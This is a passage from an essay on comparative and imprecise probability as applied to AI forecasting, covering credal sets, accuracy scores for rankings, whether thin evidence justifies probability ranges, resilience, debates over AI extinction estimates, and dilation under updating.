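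The main theorem concerns rankings of finitely many events. Suppose that each event ranks at least as high as itself and as the impossible event, and that the impossible event does not rank as high as the certain one. Then the ranking satisfies generalised finite cancellation if and only if there is a credal set such that A ranks at least as high as B exactly when every distribution in the set makes A at least as probable as B. A forecaster whose comparisons meet these conditions can therefore start with the comparisons and derive a credal set from them. Konek credits the result to Ríos Insua (1992) and to Alon and Lehrer.

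Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard (2016) showed, as Konek reports, that one distribution can agree with everything a forecaster has said even though no set of distributions fits the forecaster's ranking. The four companies are an example. Probabilities of 0.4 for W, 0.1 for X and 0.25 each for Y and Z agree with both of the forecaster's judgements, but no credal set yields those judgements while leaving W and X unranked.

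The theorem shows that a forecaster who can't rank every pair of outcomes need not be confused, because her incomplete judgements can be as consistent as a complete ranking. But it gives her no reason to leave pairs unranked, since a forecaster who ranks every pair by a single probability distribution also satisfies the axioms. So does one who ranks A above B only when B logically implies A, which leaves every uncertain event with the vacuous range of 0 to 1. Defenders of incomplete rankings therefore need a further premise, usually that opinions should be no more definite than the evidence. Whether thin evidence about AI supports that premise is a separate question.

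A forecaster can also leave a comparison partly open. A pass by the end of 2030 must rank at least as high as E, but she may have no view on whether it is strictly more likely. If she records only "at least as likely" judgements, readers cannot distinguish this lack of a view from a firm opinion that a pass by the later deadline is more likely. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) therefore treats strict and non-strict comparisons as separate kinds of judgement.

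### From comparisons to bounds

Suppose the forecaster divides the future into four outcomes: E; a first pass in 2029 to 2031; a first pass in 2032 to 2035; and no pass by the end of 2035. She thinks AI progress will either continue, in which case a pass will come soon, or stall, in which case it may take decades, and she can't say which is more likely. She judges that E and no pass by the end of 2035 are each at least as likely as a first pass in 2029 to 2031, and that a first pass in 2029 to 2031 is at least as likely as one in 2032 to 2035. She does not compare E with no pass by the end of 2035.

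These judgements place no limits on the probability of E. A distribution that puts all the probability on E satisfies them, and so does one that puts it all on "later or never". They do limit the two middle outcomes. The probability of 2029 to 2031 can't exceed a third, because two other outcomes must be at least as probable. The probability of 2032 to 2035 can't exceed a quarter, because three others must be at least as probable.

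She then adds two judgements, each comparing an event with its opposite. E is no more likely than not, and a pass by the end of 2035 is at least as likely as not. E and "later or never" therefore each have a probability of at most one half. Because "later or never" has at most one half, the other three outcomes together have at least one half. E is at least as probable as either of the other two, so it must have at least a third of that half, or one sixth. The same reasoning gives a lower bound of one sixth for "later or never".

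| Outcome | Range after three comparisons | Range after five |
|---|---|---|
| E (by the end of 2028) | 0–1 | 0.17–0.50 |
| 2029 to 2031 | 0–0.33 | 0–0.33 |
| 2032 to 2035 | 0–0.25 | 0–0.25 |
| Later or never | 0–1 | 0.17–0.50 |

Her range for E is now roughly 0.2 to 0.6, although she has never stated a number. E and "later or never" remain unranked, because E is the more likely of the two under some of the permitted distributions and the less likely under others.

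The ranges in the table come from the largest credal set that fits her comparisons, but smaller ones fit too. One of these contains just two distributions. In date order, one gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.45, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.20, and the other gives them 0.20, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.45. Checking every pair of events shows that the two distributions agree on exactly the comparisons that follow from the forecaster's five judgements, so they produce the same ordering as the largest set. But in this smaller set, E ranges from 0.20 to 0.45, and the two middle outcomes have precise probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. A reader who sees only the ordering can't tell whether the forecaster is certain that 2029 to 2031 has a probability of 0.20 or would accept anything up to a third.

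Even a complete ranking leaves the exact probabilities open. Alon and Lehrer point out that someone who says only that heads is likelier than tails could give heads almost any probability above one half. They recommend the largest credal set that fits the ranking, because it gives the widest range for each event and adds no limits that the forecaster didn't state. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, think there is no special reason to treat any one of the fitting sets as her true opinion. Both positions seem right for different purposes. The largest set is the safe choice for a reader who needs bounds, but it may make the forecaster look less opinionated than she is.

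### The price of a wrong comparison

Fitelson and McCarthy (2014), in *Towards an Epistemic Foundation for Comparative Confidence*, adapted de Finetti's second test, the one based on scores, to rankings. Their measure, as Raidl and Spohn (2020) describe it in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*, assigns a penalty to the judgement about each pair of events once the outcomes are known. If only one of the two events happened, the penalty is 0 for ranking it higher, 1 for calling the two equally likely, and 2 for ranking it lower. If both happened, or neither did, the penalty is 0 for any judgement. The loss for the whole ranking is the sum of the penalties over all pairs.

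The penalty of 2 for a wrong ranking comes from a requirement much like propriety: ranking two events in the order of their probabilities should never have a higher expected loss than any other judgement about them. Let s be the probability that A happens and B doesn't, and t the probability that B happens and A doesn't. The expected loss is 2t for ranking A above B, s + t for a tie and 2s for ranking B above A. Since s − t equals the probability of A minus the probability of B, the best judgement is to rank the more probable event higher. Other penalties would not meet the requirement. With s = 0.3 and t = 0.2, a penalty of 3 would make the expected loss 0.6 for ranking A above B and 0.5 for a tie, so a forecaster who thinks A is likelier would do better to report a tie. With s and t both 0.2, a penalty of 1.5 would make the expected loss 0.3 for either ranking and 0.4 for a tie, so she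 would do better to rank one event above the other even though she thinks them equally likely.

Fitelson and McCarthy then ask which rankings escape dominance in a weaker sense than before, where a ranking is dominated if some rival does at least as well in every outcome and better in at least one. A ranking escapes if it comes from a distribution that gives every possible outcome a probability above zero. But a ranking can also escape without coming from such a distribution. According to Raidl and Spohn, escaping dominance does not imply de Finetti's additivity axiom, let alone Scott's condition. The betting argument for cancellation therefore places stronger requirements on rankings than this accuracy argument does.

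Raidl and Spohn also doubt that accuracy can settle the matter. They construct a rival measure that rewards correct comparisons as well as penalizing wrong ones, and use it to defend ranking theory, a non-probabilistic account of belief that fails Fitelson and McCarthy's test. Their objection looks sound to me as a point about foundations, because the requirement that set the penalty at 2 already assumed probabilities. It matters less to someone who accepts probabilities and only wants to score a ranking.

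### Scoring silence

Both measures assume that the forecaster compares every pair, so neither includes a rule for pairs the forecaster doesn't compare. Raidl and Spohn say that they assume completeness for the sake of theorizing and don't want to defend it.

A tie and a missing comparison express different opinions, so one can't stand in for the other. Eva and Stern illustrate the difference with two coins. You know that the first is fair, so you judge heads and tails equally likely. The second has a black side and a grey side and an unknown bias, so you have no basis for comparing black with grey. A small increase in the probability of one side breaks a tie but can leave a missing comparison unresolved. If a forecaster judges E exactly as likely as heads on a fair coin, she must rank a draw with a 51% chance of success above E. If her range for E is 0.2 to 0.6, she can't rank E against either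 the coin flip or the draw.

In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern show that forecasters who only rank outcomes can, after learning something new, become unable to compare outcomes they had ranked before, much as probability ranges can widen. The "loss" in the title refers to these lost comparisons, and the paper does not propose a score.

So the scorer has to choose a penalty for leaving two outcomes uncompared. The table applies Fitelson and McCarthy's penalties to the pair that the forecaster didn't compare, E and "later or never", and also shows the two simplest alternatives.

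| Report | Loss if E happens | Loss if no pass by the end of 2035 | Loss if the first pass is in 2029–2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E likelier | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "Later or never" likelier | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally likely | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No comparison, if silence is free | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No comparison, if silence counts as a tie | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If a scoring rule does not penalize forecasters for declining to compare outcomes, a forecaster who makes no comparisons gets a perfect score, so she should compare outcomes only when she is certain of being right.

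If silence counts as a tie, a forecaster can no longer avoid loss by staying silent. When all her probability distributions agree that A is more likely than B, ranking A above B has a lower expected loss under each of them than staying silent. When they disagree, no report about that pair is best under all of them. But silence now scores the same, on average, as ranking the two events by coin toss, so the score can't distinguish a forecaster who withholds judgement from one who guesses.

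With an intermediate penalty for silence, a reader can no longer tell whether a silent forecaster has no opinion or a weak one. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 when exactly one of the two events happens. A forecaster with precise probabilities then does best to stay silent unless she is at least 75% sure which event it would be.

These choices connect directly to the scoring of ranges. Take a large number of lottery draws whose chances of success, r, are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and ask a forecaster to compare E with each of them. If she has a point forecast q, she ranks E above every draw with r below q and below all the others. When E happens, her mistakes are the draws that she ranked above E and that then fail. Each such draw costs 2(1 − r) on average, and averaging over all the draws gives

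∫ 2(1 − r) dr from q to 1 = (1 − q)².

When E does not happen, the same calculation gives q². Fitelson and McCarthy's measure has turned into the Brier score.

A forecaster with the range 0.2 to 0.6 ranks E above draws with chances below 0.2 and below draws with chances over 0.6, and leaves the rest uncompared. If uncompared draws carry no penalty, she loses (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 when E happens and 0.2² = 0.04 when it doesn't. This is the simple extension of de Finetti's test, in which the vacuous range of 0 to 1 always scores best. If uncompared draws count as ties, her loss is the average of the Brier scores at the two ends of her range, which is 0.40 if E happens and 0.20 if it doesn't. A point forecast of 0.4 dominates her range because it loses only 0.36 and 0.16. Under either rule, she could lower her loss by reporting something other than her real opinion, and the impossibility theorem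 for ranges shows how general this problem is.

### Counting correctly ordered pairs

Once many events have resolved, we can summarize a forecaster's ranking by looking at every pair in which one event happened and the other didn't, and calculating the share in which she ranked the one that happened higher. If ties earn half a point, this share is Fitelson and McCarthy's loss on a different scale. It equals 1 − L/(2N), where L is the total loss and N is the number of these pairs.

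Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 yes-or-no questions about AI have resolved, 8 of them as "yes". That gives 8 × 12 = 96 informative pairs. The first forecaster ranks 72 of them and skips the other 24. She gets 60 right, or 83% of those she ranked. The second ranks all 96 and gets 76 right, or 79%. If he also got 60 of her 72 pairs right, his share is lower only because of the 24 she skipped, of which he got 16 right, which is better than guessing. Giving her half a point for each skipped pair lowers her share to 75%.

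The same effect appears when Jev, an AI judge, compares pairs of responses. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) reports that raising the minimum confidence for keeping a judgement from 0.7 to 0.95 increased Jev's accuracy from 78.66% to 86.69% but left only 38.24% of the samples. When Jev rated single responses, accuracy rose from 46.89% to 69.27%, but only 1.72% of the samples remained. The share of correct comparisons means little without the coverage, which is the share of pairs that the judge or forecaster compared. Two forecasters should also be compared on the pairs that both ranked.

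Researchers who study judgements of quality can build known quality differences into a set of texts and test how well people's judgements recover them. *JudgmentBench* (2026) does this and reports both the share of single comparisons that were correct and the correlation between the whole recovered ranking and the true one. Forecasters have no true ranking of probabilities to compare with. If two events both happen, for example, nobody learns which was more probable beforehand.

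The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. The 96 pairs come from only 20 events, and a forecaster who misplaces a single event that happened can get 12 of them wrong. The share also measures only order, so a forecaster who gives 0.9 to a group of events of which a fifth happen, and 0.8 to another group of which a tenth happen, gets the same share as if she had given the accurate probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1.

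## Does thin evidence about advanced AI justify a range?

Consistency doesn't favour ranges over single numbers, so defenders of ranges need a premise about what evidence permits. The best-known one comes from the philosopher James Joyce, who held that a person's *credences*, or degrees of belief, should be only as specific as her evidence. Elga (2010) disagrees in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, where he quotes the claim that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". He also quotes and disagrees with Isaac Levi, another defender of ranges, who thought that a definite number could be "unwarranted and arbitrary".

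### From unspecific evidence to a range

In Elga's example of unspecific evidence, a stranger stops you in the street and starts pulling things out of a bag. The first three are a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nothing you have seen seems to favour 0.44 over 0.78 or 0.21 as the probability that the next thing is toothpaste.

The argument for a range starts from the premise that evidence supports some probabilities and excludes others. Thin evidence excludes few, so it leaves a wide set. Anyone who picks one probability from that set adopts an opinion that her evidence doesn't support, which she shouldn't do. She should therefore adopt the whole set.

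Joyce compares two coins to argue against picking a single probability when evidence is thin. You know the first coin is fair. The second comes from a factory that can make coins of any bias, and you have no idea which bias yours has. Many people would give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, although they know a great deal about one and almost nothing about the other.

The trouble appears over many tosses. Suppose you treat every bias of the factory coin as equally likely. Each possible number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, then has a probability of 1/101. "Fewer than 17 heads" covers 17 of those numbers, so its probability is 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) reports that Joyce asks whether you know enough to call it a mistake to bet $100 on the die instead. A person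 who claims to know nothing about the coin now has a firm preference between two bets whose probabilities differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

For E, even 0.5 is hard to defend. It comes from the *principle of indifference*, under which people divide their credence equally among possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. The division is obvious for a coin, which has two sides, but the future of AI has no natural division. If the possibilities are "E" and "not E", E gets one half. If they are a pass by 2028, a pass between 2029 and 2035, and a later pass or none, E gets one third. Precise forecasting is therefore harder for AI than the coin example suggests.

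Carr distinguishes two ways evidence can be thin. There may be very little of it, as with the bag, or there may be plenty that conflicts, as in a trial where both sides have presented strong and detailed cases. Forecasts of human extinction resemble the bag. Forecasts of test results look more like the trial, because AI systems have taken many tests and people disagree about what the results imply. A defender of ranges can apply Joyce's premise to both, but more data would help in the first case, while in the second the forecaster needs a better way to weigh the data she already has.

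### Ellsberg's urn and the test of small improvements

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to treat known and unknown chances differently. In one of them, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can bet on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

| Bet | Wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | 1/3 |
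| B | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| C | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. No single probability distribution explains both preferences for someone who just wants the better chance of winning. Preferring A to B means thinking red is more likely than black, while preferring D to C means thinking the opposite, because yellow wins both C and D. A person with a range of probabilities for black can hold both preferences if she compares the bets by their worst-case chances of winning, since A beats B by 1/3 to 0 and D beats C by 2/3 to 1/3.

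But the choices don't establish that she *should* have a range. Someone could make the same choices while giving black a probability of exactly 1/3, if they dislike betting at unknown odds. She could also remove the unknown odds herself if she is allowed to bet on either black or yellow. Tossing a fair coin to pick the color gives her a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Ellsberg's urn is therefore good evidence that ranges describe something real about people's choices, but only weak evidence about what rationality requires.

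The test of small improvements examines a forecaster's opinion more directly, because it distinguishes judging two bets equal from being unable to compare them. Suppose she has no preference between £100 if E happens and £100 if a fair coin lands heads. If she still has no preference when the coin's prize rises to £101, she was unable to compare the two bets.

Her probability for E ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, so the bet on E is worth between £20 and £60. The coin bet is worth half its prize, so it is clearly better if the prize is above £120 and clearly worse if the prize is below £40. Her range therefore implies that she should have no preference when the prize is between those figures.

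A forecaster with a precise credence could behave the same way. Carr points out that people often can't identify their own credences by introspection. The forecaster may have a precise credence in E but not know it exactly enough to notice that an extra pound makes a difference. Asking her many times could help to tell the two explanations apart. If she has a precise credence that she knows only roughly, she should choose the coin slightly more often each time its prize goes up. A range by itself doesn't imply this gradual shift between £40 and £120, so observing it would suggest that she is closer to having a single probability than she thinks.

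### Why 0.2 and not 0.21?

Carr's main objection is that Joyce's premise also counts against ranges. If the evidence about the bag can't justify 0.44 over 0.45, it can hardly justify the range 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.2 to 0.80001. Likewise, a forecaster who gives a range for E because she thinks 0.4 is too specific has to choose two endpoints that are just as specific.

She considers three replies that a defender of ranges could make. The first is to allow several different ranges as reasonable responses to the same evidence. But a precise forecaster can likewise allow several different single numbers, so the range no longer has an advantage. The second is to require the vacuous range, 0 to 1, whenever the objective chance is unknown. Since people hardly ever know objective chances, almost all their uncertain opinions would become 0 to 1, although they can surely be more confident of some hypotheses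 than of others.

The third is to blur the ends of the range by giving more weight to probabilities in the middle and less to those near the edges. Carr thinks this is the natural answer, but that it gives up the imprecise view by turning the set of probabilities into a precise distribution over them. The weights measure how well each probability fits the evidence, and a person already has ordinary degrees of belief about that.

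She thinks the doubt belongs in a person's other opinions. Someone who gives the factory coin a 0.5 probability of heads can also say that they have no idea what its bias is, doubt that it is fair, and are unsure whether 0.5 is the right response to their evidence. None of this contradicts the 0.5, so she thinks Joyce was wrong to treat a precise credence as a claim to know the coin's chances. She also denies that unclear evidence requires an unclear opinion. If I promise you £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and you arrive in trousers that are only arguably neon yellow, it may be unclear whether I owe you the money, but that doesn't mean I must pay you in some unclear way.

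This is a strong reply to the claim that thin evidence *requires* a range, but it is weaker as guidance for someone who has to publish a forecast. Carr says that her view doesn't settle which single number to hold, and that it shouldn't, because its point is that people should be unsure. So it doesn't help a forecaster who can't choose between 0.40 and 0.45. The forecast's readers are also worse off than the forecaster, since they see the 0.4 but not the doubts that go with it.

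The objection also doesn't apply equally to every range. Peter Walley distinguished a range that describes a person's whole opinion from one that describes only the part she has worked out or revealed so far. Carr directs her argument at the first kind. A respondent who spends five minutes on a survey can give "0.2 to 0.6" as a range of the second kind, meaning that she has ruled out the values outside it and stopped there. When she stopped then partly explains where the ends fall. But such a range shows only that she hasn't arrived at a single number, not that the evidence is too thin for one.

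Carr argues that precise credences are always permissible, but a defender of ranges could accept that and still use ranges. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, goes further, arguing that even permitting imprecise credences is problematic for anyone who judges credences by their accuracy alone.

### One number and a statement of resilience

A forecaster can give a single number and still say how unsure she is of it. Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, proposes adding a statement of *resilience*, meaning how far the number would move with more thought or evidence. Instead of "roughly 0.4", a forecaster might write "0.37, but another hour's thought could double or halve it", or give 0.37 with a standard error of about 0.1. Rounding loses information, and the error can carry into later calculations. If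 an analyst rounds a 12% risk of famine to 10% and uses it to estimate the value of relief, that estimate falls by a sixth.

The two coins show how resilience can express some of what Joyce wanted a range to express. Suppose you will see three tosses before you predict a fourth. For the coin known to be fair, your probability of heads will still be 0.5. For the factory coin, with every bias equally likely at the start, it will be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on whether you see zero, one, two or three heads. These four results are equally likely, so the typical (root mean square) move is about 0.22. You can therefore distinguish the coins with precise forecasts, by giving 0.5 for each and adding that three tosses won't change the first probability but will typically move the second by about 0.22.

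Another advantage of resilience is that we can check it before the event. If forecasters say how much they expect their probabilities to change in a year, we can compare that with how much they did change, over many questions. The check isn't perfect, because forecasters control their own revisions and may deliberately revise by the amount they predicted.

A forecaster also has to say which evidence she has in mind, because her probability will eventually go to 0 or 1, when E is settled. If she is coherent and starts at p, the squares of all her revisions, including the last, have an expected sum of p(1 − p). At 0.4 that is 0.24, however good or bad her evidence, and only the timing of the revisions varies. If she expects next year's results to take her to 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, the squared revision is 0.04, a sixth of the total. A forecast based on thin evidence can have large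 revisions early on.

A forecast can be resilient even when the evidence behind it is thin. If nothing informative about a question will appear for decades, a forecaster who guesses 5% can expect to say 5% next year and the year after, so her forecast is extremely resilient but still a guess. Resilience measures how much she expects to learn, which is a good guide to the quality of her evidence only when better evidence is coming. It often will be for E, because people run new tests on AI systems all the time, but it may not be for extinction. Lewis's approach can be extended to this case by asking how far the forecast might be from the one a hypothetical panel of experts would give after long study. However, nobody will ever check that comparison, and if the evidence is thin for everyone, the panel may not have a well-founded number either.

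### A distribution over probabilities

Another way to keep a single probability is to weight each candidate value. Suppose the forecaster thinks 0.2 and 0.6 are equally likely to be the right probability for E, where "right" could mean the probability a much better informed person would give. Her own probability for E is then the weighted average, 0.4, and she can still report the two values behind it.

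For a single event, only that average counts. If p is the uncertain probability and she reports q, her expected Brier loss is the average of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² over her distribution. Both terms depend on p in a straight line, so the result is

m(1 − q)² + (1 − m)q²,

where m is the mean. The spread has disappeared. A forecaster who is sure of 0.4 and one who is split between 0.2 and 0.6 have the same best report and the same expected loss, and no score based on E alone could tell them apart.

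*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes this observation in a note and adds that the median may be closer to what people mean by their "true belief". The median and mean differ greatly when the distribution is lopsided. With equal weights on 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. The best report under the logarithmic score is again the mean, which in this example is about a third of the highest value. The essay's main text therefore exaggerates when it claims that a forecaster with a range should report its higher end because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates so severely.

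The spread does matter when two events depend on the same unknown. Suppose a second test is as hard as the first, and the results are independent once we know the right probability. A forecaster who is sure of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.4² = 0.16 to passing both. One who is split evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 gives the average of 0.04 and 0.36, which is 0.20. Asking related questions can therefore reveal a distribution that asking only one would not.

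Some analysts apply the same idea to the parameters of a longer argument, such as the six conditional premises in Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk. In an invented example, each premise has a right probability of either 0.3 or 0.9, equally likely and independent of the others. The average for each is 0.6, so the conclusion has a probability of 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. About two thirds of the possible combinations put it below 2%, and about a tenth put it above 17%. This spread suggests that research should try to find out whether we are in one of the few very dangerous cases. But for a decision that depends on whether this one catastrophe happens, the probability is still 4.7%, even though most of the combinations put it below 2%.

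That figure also depends heavily on treating the premises' probabilities as independent. If they are all high or all low together, the average rises to about 27%, even though the distribution for each premise is the same. A careful forecaster who puts a distribution on every parameter can easily overlook this, and it changes the answer more than most disputes about individual premises would.

Defenders of ranges can reply that the weights in any such distribution are as hard to justify as the original number. Moving the weight on 0.2 from a half to three quarters lowers the forecast for E from 0.4 to 0.3, and if nothing in the evidence favours one set of weights, the choice between those forecasts is still arbitrary. The argument about arbitrariness then seems to favour neither side, since both have to write down numbers they can't fully defend. The reasons for preferring one side must come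 from elsewhere, such as how ranges respond to new information (some widen whatever the information turns out to be) and what decisions they lead to.

### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The dispute over forecasts of AI catastrophe began with a different worry, about how governments use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a probability that nobody can justify to a sceptic, and that nobody can justify the estimates for human extinction from AI in this way. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

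A forecaster could justify such a number from past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI. The proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are weak evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. She could also use a theory. This works quite well for asteroids, because scientists can use thousands of small impacts and some physics to estimate how often a very large one will strike. There is nothing comparable for technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely.

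In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with a quarter of them above 12% and a quarter below 0.25%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. The reasons behind these figures were mostly informal stories about what an AI might do. The figures are now four years old, but the essay's point is about their spread and the reasons for them.

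A good track record might still give us a reason to trust someone's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it can do so for forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

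Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and luck on the other questions cancels out. Around 100,000 questions are then enough under either score, or around 1,000 if all of them concern events that rare. Scoring can therefore detect exaggerated small risks much better than the essay suggests. It is still difficult in practice, because nobody has 1,000 settled questions about events that resemble human extinction.

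Several professional forecasters have defended the numbers. They point out that critics who call the risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, in a word that readers will interpret in very different ways. Numbers also help people notice inconsistencies in their beliefs that they would probably miss if they used only words. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. She says she would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack cut off America's electricity for a day, and she gives such an attack a 1% chance. Her answers conflict, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total.

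The defenders also mention unusual events that people have forecast with some success. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February, though some newspapers had confidently predicted that it wouldn't. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us much about a forecast of extinction by 2100, because invasions have many precedents and new evidence about this one appeared every week.

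These are good arguments for using numbers instead of words, but not for using a single number. The sceptic could have given ranges, and her readers could have checked those for conflicts in the same way. The case against extinction probabilities doesn't support ranges in particular either. A forecaster who fully accepted it would be left with something close to the vacuous range, and a minister would learn little from being told that the risk is between zero and 12%.

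The essay's own advice comes close to reasoning with a range. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that are compatible with many estimates of the risk and that help even if it is negligible. A reader reasonably asks, in a comment under the essay, why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Testing a policy only at the bottom of a range risks doing too little in order to avoid doing too much, and thin evidence doesn't justify that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A forecaster can consistently make that comparison without knowing how large the risk is, but it needs its own evidence.

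Narayanan and Kapoor are much more favourable to forecasts of milestones, such as results on particular tests, because forecasters can build a track record on them. E is a milestone of this kind. But they warn that a milestone with clear rules may mean little. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% probability to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed with it because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. A forecaster who gives E a wide range should therefore check whether she is unsure about AI or about the wording. Better wording removes doubt about the wording without any theory of imprecise probability.

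### Should a range widen as events become less familiar?

Some participants in the debate over AI timelines conclude that thin evidence calls for a range, and that the range should be wider the less an event resembles anything in the past. Their reason is that intuition is only as reliable as the experience that trained it. A weather forecaster learns every day whether she was right, while someone predicting when AI will match human experts gets almost no feedback on that question, and equally well-informed people still disagree with her.

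On this view, a forecaster should notice when she has no reason to prefer one central estimate to another, and carry both through the calculation. For example, she might be unsure whether a quantity in her model has a median of 40 or 50 because every argument for either is offset by another. She may still have good reason to think that 2030 is a better median date for human-level AI than 2060, which is too late.

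Critics answer that forecasters have coped reasonably well as questions became more novel, so it is unclear why they should have to stop giving medians for AI. Proponents of ranges reply that past success shows only that people can forecast some subjects with some precision, not how precisely they can forecast AI.

Neither side has shown how to work out the width of a range from the novelty of the subject. One way would be to sort old questions by subject and compare how often events given the same forecast happened in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that events given 0.4 happened between 35% and 45% of the time in every familiar subject, but anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time across new ones. A forecaster inclined to say 0.4 about AI would then have a factual basis for a range of 0.2 to 0.6. A precise forecaster could still average over the subjects, but she would have to decide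 which of them AI most resembles, which is hard to judge because AI is new.

Poor skill on new questions wouldn't by itself favour ranges, since a forecaster can also respond by making her single number less extreme. In a familiar subject, she can move it towards the usual frequency of such events. But AI extinction has no usual frequency, and moving towards 0.5 would be absurd. This lack of a frequency to move towards looks to be the best argument for a range in AI forecasting. The argument applies much less strongly to E, where earlier tests provide at least a rough frequency.

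### Wide distributions of dates

Many AI forecasters accept that the evidence is thin and respond with a wide but precise distribution of dates, as Kokotajlo does. Advocates argue that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a short span of years, and that plans should allow for both early and late arrival. Both points are sensible, and a forecaster can accept them without giving up precision.

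A forecaster who widens such a distribution still commits to precise probabilities. If her 80% interval begins three years from now, she assigns exactly 10% to anything earlier. Moving the far end from 2050 to 2100 only changes her claim about the second half of the century, so it can't express that her evidence about the next three years is especially poor.

The difference matters in planning. Suppose an author is considering a book that will be worth nothing if E happens before she finishes it at the end of 2028. If she gives E a single probability of 0.2, the book's expected value is 80% of what it would be without E. If she gives a range of 0.2 to 0.6, it is between 40% and 80%. When her next-best option is worth 30% as much as the book would be without E, she should write the book under either forecast. When that option is worth 60%, the range doesn't settle the question. A single probability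 would give her an answer, but she may have found no good reason to choose that number.

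## What happens when ranges are updated and acted on?

The author deciding whether to write her book could wait for more evidence, hoping it narrows her range for E. Whether it does depends partly on how she revises the range. Under the standard method, she conditions every distribution in her credal set on the evidence, just as a precise forecaster conditions her single distribution. In each distribution, the new probability of an event is the old probability that the event and the evidence both occur, divided by the old probability of the evidence. She drops any distribution that gave the evidence zero probability. Her new range for E runs from the lowest revised probability of E to the highest.

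Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system passes an easier version of the test in 2027, and that under every distribution this result is three times as likely if E will happen as if it won't. Conditioning then triples the odds on E. At the lower end they rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 0.43, and at the upper end from 3:2 to 9:2, a probability of 0.82. The range moves up a long way, but its width only falls from 0.40 to 0.39. A second, independent result of the same strength would move the range to between 0.69 and 0.93.

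Both calculations assume that the result changes the odds by the same factor under every distribution. If the easier test is irrelevant under the distribution at 0.2 but the result still triples the odds under the one at 0.6, the new range is 0.2 to 0.82, and the evidence has made the forecaster less precise.

### Dilation

Sometimes a range widens whatever the forecaster learns, an effect theorists call *dilation*. Suppose that in January 2029 a friend knows whether E happened and has also tossed a fair coin, independent of E. The forecaster has been out of touch and knows neither result, so she still gives E a range of 0.2 to 0.6. The friend will tell her only whether the two results match, where "match" means heads if E happened and tails if it did not.

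Take one distribution from her set and let p be its probability for E. Because the coin is fair and independent of E, the four possible combinations have these probabilities:

| | E happened | E did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Tails | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

The results match in the top left and bottom right cells, whose probabilities add up to p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. If the friend reports a match, the probability of heads is therefore p/2 divided by 1/2, which is p. If he reports a mismatch, it is (1 − p)/2 divided by 1/2, which is 1 − p.

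Before the friend speaks, every distribution gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the friend reports a match, the probability of heads becomes a range of 0.2 to 0.6. If the friend reports a mismatch, it becomes 0.4 to 0.8. The range for E stays at 0.2 to 0.6 in both cases, so she has lost her precise probability for heads without learning anything about E.

In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), Gong and Meng say that an event dilates if, whatever result is observed, its updated range contains the original range and is wider. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives an extreme example with two coin tosses. Suppose you know each toss has a 0.5 probability of landing heads but have no idea whether the first affects the second. Your credal set then includes one distribution in which the second toss always matches the first and another in which it never does. Whichever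 way the first toss lands, your range for heads on the second widens from exactly 0.5 to the vacuous range.

### White's objection and the replies

The philosopher Roger White used a similar case in 2010 to argue against ranges, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains. He takes a proposition you know nothing about and its negation, writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the marks that show which side is which. He tosses the coin and you see the proposition facing up, so the coin landed heads if and only if the proposition is true. Your range for the proposition is 0 to 1, so your range for heads becomes 0 to 1 too. The same would have happened if the negation had landed facing up.

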